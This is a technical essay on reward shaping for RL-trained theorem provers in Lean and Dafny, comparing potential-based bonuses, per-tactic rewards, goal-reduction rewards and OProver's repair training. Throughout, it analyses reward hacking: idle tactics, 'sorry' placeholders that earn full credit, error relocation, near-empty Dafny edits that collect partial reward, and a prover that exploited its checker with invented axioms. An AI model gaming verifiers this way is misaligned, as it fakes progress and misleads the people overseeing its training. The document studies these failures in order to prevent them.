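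Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any added reward that is not a difference of potentials may make a worse policy optimal. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which attempts score best, and that repeated bonuses can favor longer attempts. If a prover earned 0.05 for each accepted tactic and 1 for a finished proof, twenty tactics that each proved an unneeded fact would earn as much as finishing the proof.

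### Conditions of the guarantee

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that in tasks of limited length, every final state must have potential 0. If a model runs out of rounds with the helper 0 ≤ t² still unproved, the program must treat the potential of the last draft as 0 instead of 0.95. Otherwise the model would earn 0.55 for a proof it never finished, and training could favor drafts that look nearly complete.

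This condition matters for a model that makes only one edit per attempt. Every edit then leads to a final state, so every edit gets the same bonus, −0.40, and the bonus doesn't distinguish better edits from worse ones. A program could still use the last column of the table as the reward, but the model would then learn to leave the best possible draft for another prover. That is a reasonable goal if another prover takes over. However, the guarantee doesn't cover this reward, and the model could exploit any mistake in Φ.

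The bonus must also use the same discount factor as the task. If the task multiplies rewards by 0.9 for each later step but the bonus is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), moving from a draft worth 0.15 to one worth 0.40 and back earns a net bonus of 0.25 − 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.025.

Sources differ on whether Φ may change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* cites a proof that the guarantee survives a changing potential, while *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential and the policy change together. The cancellation explains both positions, because it works if the number subtracted when the model leaves a draft is the same number added when it arrived. A program that estimates completion probabilities should therefore store the estimate for each visit to a draft and use it in both bonuses.

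The training algorithm can weaken the guarantee too. Many provers train with GRPO, which samples a group of attempts at the same theorem, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Summing the bonuses in an attempt gives −Φ(s₀) for every attempt, so subtracting the average removes them. The bonuses can help only if each edit receives its own credit. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, applies a difference of potentials under GRPO's normalization and presents the theory as an argument for the form of the reward, not as a guarantee for the whole method.

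### What an inaccurate potential does

The guarantee holds even if Φ is inaccurate. Suppose a language model estimates the potentials, overlooks the false helper in edit D and gives the draft 0.90. The edit then earns +0.50, almost as much as edit A. If the false helper stays in the proof, the attempt fails and the last bonus is 0 − 0.90, which brings the total to −0.40, while edit A still leads to a total of 0.60.

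A training method can still learn to avoid edit D if it credits each edit with all the reward that follows, but it will keep rewarding the false helper if it counts only the immediate bonus.

An inaccurate potential mainly affects the speed of learning. For algorithms that estimate the value of each action in each state, Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding the shaping bonus produces the same updates as using the potential to set the initial estimates. A good potential therefore reduces the initial error, as *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) notes. A bad one gives the learner wrong initial estimates, which it has to correct from finished attempts. Such attempts are rare on a hard theorem, so the correction may take a long time.

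### Rewards for single tactics

Kim and Yun use Lean's result for each tactic instead of estimating a potential, and combine it with a reward for the whole proof. If the proof passes, every tactic scores 1. In a failed proof, each tactic before the first error scores −0.05, and the failing tactic and everything after it score −0.1. They justify this first-error rule on the grounds that a language model writes from left to right, so everything after an error builds on an invalid beginning.

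The program then subtracts the success rate of all attempts at the theorem from each tactic's score. If one attempt in four passes, tactics in the successful proof get 0.75, sound tactics in the failed proofs get −0.30, and tactics from the first error onward get −0.35. This credit goes to the first token of each tactic, which is usually part of the tactic's name. Every token also receives GRPO's usual credit for whether the whole proof succeeded.

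They trained two provers with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 examples, with four attempts at each. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with 32 or 64 attempts on miniF2F and on ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics.

| Model and training | miniF2F, 32 | miniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, before this training | 55.9 | 56.7 | 17.2 | 19.1 |
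| STP-Lean, outcome reward only | 55.7 | 57.9 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| STP-Lean, outcome and tactic rewards | 57.1 | 59.2 | 18.6 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, before this training | 54.9 | 57.2 | 16.8 | 17.7 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, outcome reward only | 55.3 | 57.4 | 16.8 | 17.6 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, outcome and tactic rewards | 56.3 | 57.8 | 17.6 | 18.5 |

Adding tactic rewards beat outcome-only training in seven of the eight comparisons and tied in the other. The gains were small, at most 1.4 percentage points, or three to four of miniF2F's 244 test problems. With tactic rewards alone, STP-Lean did worse, scoring 56.8% on miniF2F and 17.9% on ProofNet with 64 attempts.

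The first-error rule seems to have helped. Without it, STP-Lean's four scores fell by 0.7 to 1.2 points. The evidence for giving sound tactics a milder penalty is weaker. When Kim and Yun gave every tactic in a failed proof a reward of −0.1, the miniF2F score rose from 57.1% to 57.7% with 32 attempts but fell from 59.2% to 58.7% with 64. Both ProofNet scores fell by about one point.

### Idle tactics before the first error

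These rewards can't separate a useful tactic from an idle one in a failed proof. Kim and Yun illustrate this with a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad about functions f on the integers that satisfy

f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for all a and b.

The task includes showing that every such f is either always 0 or of the form f(z) = 2z + c. Their trained model substituted nine pairs of numbers, such as a = 0 and b = 1, simplified the results and called `omega`, which failed. The call to `omega` scored −0.1, while each of the nine substitutions scored −0.05 because Lean accepted it.

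A more useful attempt would keep b general. Setting a = 1 gives f(2) + 2f(b) = f(f(b + 1)). Setting a = 0 and replacing b with b + 1 gives f(0) + 2f(b + 1) = f(f(b + 1)). Together these equations imply that f(b + 1) − f(b) is the same for every b, so f is linear, which is most of the solution. But if a later tactic failed, these two substitutions would score −0.05 each, the same as the nine numerical ones.

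The rule can even give a better score to an edit that moves the error. If each line of the running example counts as one tactic, the original draft scores −0.1 for the `key` line and −0.1 for the last line, since the last line comes after an error. In edit B, which weakens the claim, the `key` line passes and scores −0.05, while the last line still scores −0.1. Edits C and D would score −0.05 on every line if the checker counts placeholders as failures of the proof but not as errors in a tactic. Kim and Yun trained on whole proofs, not on repairs, so their results don't show how often a model would learn such edits.

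They relate their rewards to potential-based shaping through the idealized account mentioned earlier, in which the chance of finishing the proof rises with every accepted tactic until the first error, when it drops to zero. A real prover's chance can also stay the same after an accepted tactic, or fall if the tactic leaves a false goal. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) applies shaping to written reasoning. It multiplies the chances that each step avoids a mistake, so its probability of success can never rise and a repair cannot earn credit.

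Kim and Yun also show that the tactic rewards in any one proof can be written as differences of a potential, but this is true of any sequence of rewards, because one can choose the potentials afterwards to fit. The guarantee of preserving the best policy requires a single potential Φ that works for all attempts. Under Kim and Yun's rule, the same opening tactic scores 1 if the proof later succeeds and −0.05 if it fails, so no such Φ exists. They do not claim this guarantee for their method.

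### Rewards for closing goals

A reward based on open goals might seem to fill this gap, since an idle fact leaves the main goal open. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, tested one while training a 7-billion-parameter prover that checks its draft with Lean and revises it. If a tactic changes the number of open goals from g to g′, it scores

max(0, 1 − g′/g).

Closing one of two goals scores 0.5, and closing the only goal scores 1. A tactic that leaves the number of open goals unchanged or raises it scores 0.

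They compared this reward with two others, one based on the number of tactics and one on how much work each tactic automates. The percentages are for miniF2F with 32 attempts per problem:

| Reward | Solved |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 63.1% |
| Success or failure only | 68.4% |
| Success or failure, plus number of tactics | 69.2% |
| Success or failure, plus automation | 68.0% |
| Success or failure, plus goal reduction | 67.2% |

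Goal reduction scored 1.2 points below the plain reward, a difference of about three problems, which could easily be chance. The experiment also provides little evidence about partial progress, because Ji and colleagues added the extra rewards only to successful proofs. A failed proof that had closed nine of ten goals got no more reward than one that had closed none.

If a system did apply the formula to unfinished proofs, several kinds of edit would mislead it:

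- In the earlier theorem with three inequalities, splitting the goal is a sound first step, but it raises the count from one to three and scores 0.
- Closing those three goals then scores 1/3, 1/2 and 1, so the last goal is worth three times as much as the first, even if it is the easiest.
- To prove that an even number greater than 3 exists, a model might choose 4 or 5. The number of goals is the same after either choice, but only 4 can work.
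- A placeholder closes the current goal, so `sorry` can earn the maximum score.

Like the reward for the cyclist, the formula also ignores increases. If the scores were added up, splitting the theorem into three inequalities and proving each one would earn 0 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1, or about 1.83, while one tactic that proved the whole theorem would earn 1. Using minus the number of open goals as a potential avoids rewarding the unnecessary split. With γ = 1, splitting loses 2 and closing the three goals earns 3, for the same net gain of 1 as the single tactic. This potential would still measure progress poorly.

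### How OProver trains on repairs

OProver, the prover that passes Lean's raw messages back to its model, rewards only finished proofs. A round whose proof Lean verifies earns 0.8, plus 0.2 if the answer is in the right format. Every other round earns 0. During training, OProver samples eight runs per theorem, each with up to four rounds for the smaller model and up to two for the larger, and compares the rewards of all rounds together.

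When a repair is rewarded only if it completes the proof, a shallow repair gets no reward, but neither does a real repair that leaves the proof incomplete. For example, if the second round supplies the missing idea and the third completes the proof, only the third is rewarded.

A model can also learn useful intermediate repairs through supervised fine-tuning, by imitating examples. *OProver* takes these examples from runs that eventually succeeded. Each example contains a failed proof, Lean's message and the next version of the proof. The filters remove repeated examples and revisions that change fewer than three tokens, among other cases, but they don't test whether a revision made progress. If a run only moved an error in round two, then started over and succeeded in round three, the model would learn from both revisions.

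OProver's full collection has about 280,000 repair examples from 164,000 runs. Each run stops at its first verified proof, so it can supply at most one example that ends in success. At least 116,000 examples must therefore end in a proof that Lean still rejected. Some are steps toward a proof and others are probably shallow, but the paper does not report how many.

One of the paper's case studies shows how hard shallow repairs can be to classify. In its first draft for a 1963 Putnam problem, the model tried to derive a contradiction from the problem's hypotheses, and Lean reported a type mismatch. The next draft replaced the argument with `sorry`, which the paper presents as restoring a workable starting point. The edit proves nothing, but it removes a plan that could never have worked, because the hypotheses don't contradict each other. The new draft is therefore more likely to be completed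 than one that has to keep the plan, though it is no further along than an empty proof.

Trained this way, OProver benefits from repair. When the total number of attempts was fixed at a moderate or large budget, its results on four of five benchmarks kept improving as the number of revision rounds increased to 16, the most tested. On PutnamBench, the hardest benchmark, the larger model did better with eight rounds than with 16 (11.3% against 10.7% with 256 attempts). In Li and Li's experiments, by contrast, models without special repair training usually did no better, and often worse, when shown their failed proofs. But OProver differs from those models in many ways, and no experiment isolates the effect of its reward.

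### Hard theorems and the missing signal

The main argument for rewarding only finished proofs is that Lean can check them. The reward needs no estimate of progress, and a model can exploit it only through a flaw in the checker, as LongCat-Flash-Prover did with its invented axioms. If the reward also includes a potential based on a language model's judgment, the prover can exploit that too if the program gets any of the conditions for potential-based shaping wrong.

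The cost is that hard theorems provide little signal. With GRPO, a group of attempts teaches the model something only if their rewards differ. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that a group of K attempts includes both successes and failures is

1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ,

as Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, explains. With eight attempts, this is 99% for p = 0.5, 8% for p = 0.01 and less than 1% for p = 0.001.

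Training programs therefore tend to drop the hardest theorems. *OProver* uses only theorems that some runs prove and others don't. Ji and colleagues kept statements that their starting model proved in one-eighth to one-half of its attempts, which left 3,800 for one model and 1,700 for another. They say the shortage of usable hard problems is a likely reason their stronger model gained less.

Kim and Yun's tactic rewards still provide a signal when every attempt fails, since the failing tactics score lower than the ones before them. But that signal reflects only whether Lean accepted a step. The probability of completing the proof from that point would be more informative. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) notes that estimating success from a given state requires many runs from that state, which is impractical for robots that can't be reset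 at will. Proofs are better suited to this because a draft can be copied for each run.

These estimates take extra computing time. OProver's smaller model produces up to 32 drafts per theorem in each training step, so running a prover four times from each draft would require up to 128 more attempts. Four attempts are far too few to judge a single edit, but training averages over many edits, so it can use noisier estimates. The method still doesn't help with the hardest theorems, because every estimate there is 0.

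Another option is to keep the reward for finished proofs and make the tasks easier. Ji and colleagues suggest giving the model a partial proof or some of the subgoals of a theorem it can't prove. In the earlier example, the prover finished the theorem in 1% of attempts and each of three helpers in 20%. A group of eight attempts therefore has an 8% chance of being useful for the theorem and an 83% chance for each helper. Lean can check that the helpers suffice to prove the theorem, and a false helper brings no reward because no attempt can prove it. Because the reward stays exact, this seems a better first choice than rewarding cleared errors or closed goals. Training could then add the change in completion probability as a shaping bonus for theorems that the prover sometimes finishes.

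### Partial credit and empty repairs

No one appears to have measured error relocation in a training run. The closest case is Tan's work with Dafny, a language in which programmers state what a program should do and an automatic solver checks that it does. Tan trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write Dafny programs, allowing it up to three repairs after a failed first attempt.

The reward gave partial credit of 0.1 to programs that built but failed verification. Programs that failed to build received 0, and verified programs received 1, reduced by a quarter for each extra attempt. Changing the specification or bypassing the verifier carried a penalty of 0.5. During training, the share of validation attempts that built rose from about 5% to 67%, while the share that verified rose from 1–2% to about 10%. The share of tasks the model solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%.

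Most of that improvement came from better first attempts. In 800 logged training runs, 558 first attempts failed, and only 14 of those runs ended in a verified program. In 293 of the 558 (52.5%), the model later submitted an empty or nearly empty edit. In one run, the first attempt was a substantial program with a loop invariant that Dafny couldn't establish. The next attempt was almost empty, but it earned the same reward of 0.1 because it built.

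Tan does not show that the partial credit caused this collapse. But the reward did nothing to discourage it, because a program missing one argument could score the same as one missing nearly everything. We also can't tell from the logs how often a repair moved the original failure elsewhere. To measure that, researchers would need to save every draft during a training run and compare the remaining obligations before and after each edit, preferably under two different rewards.
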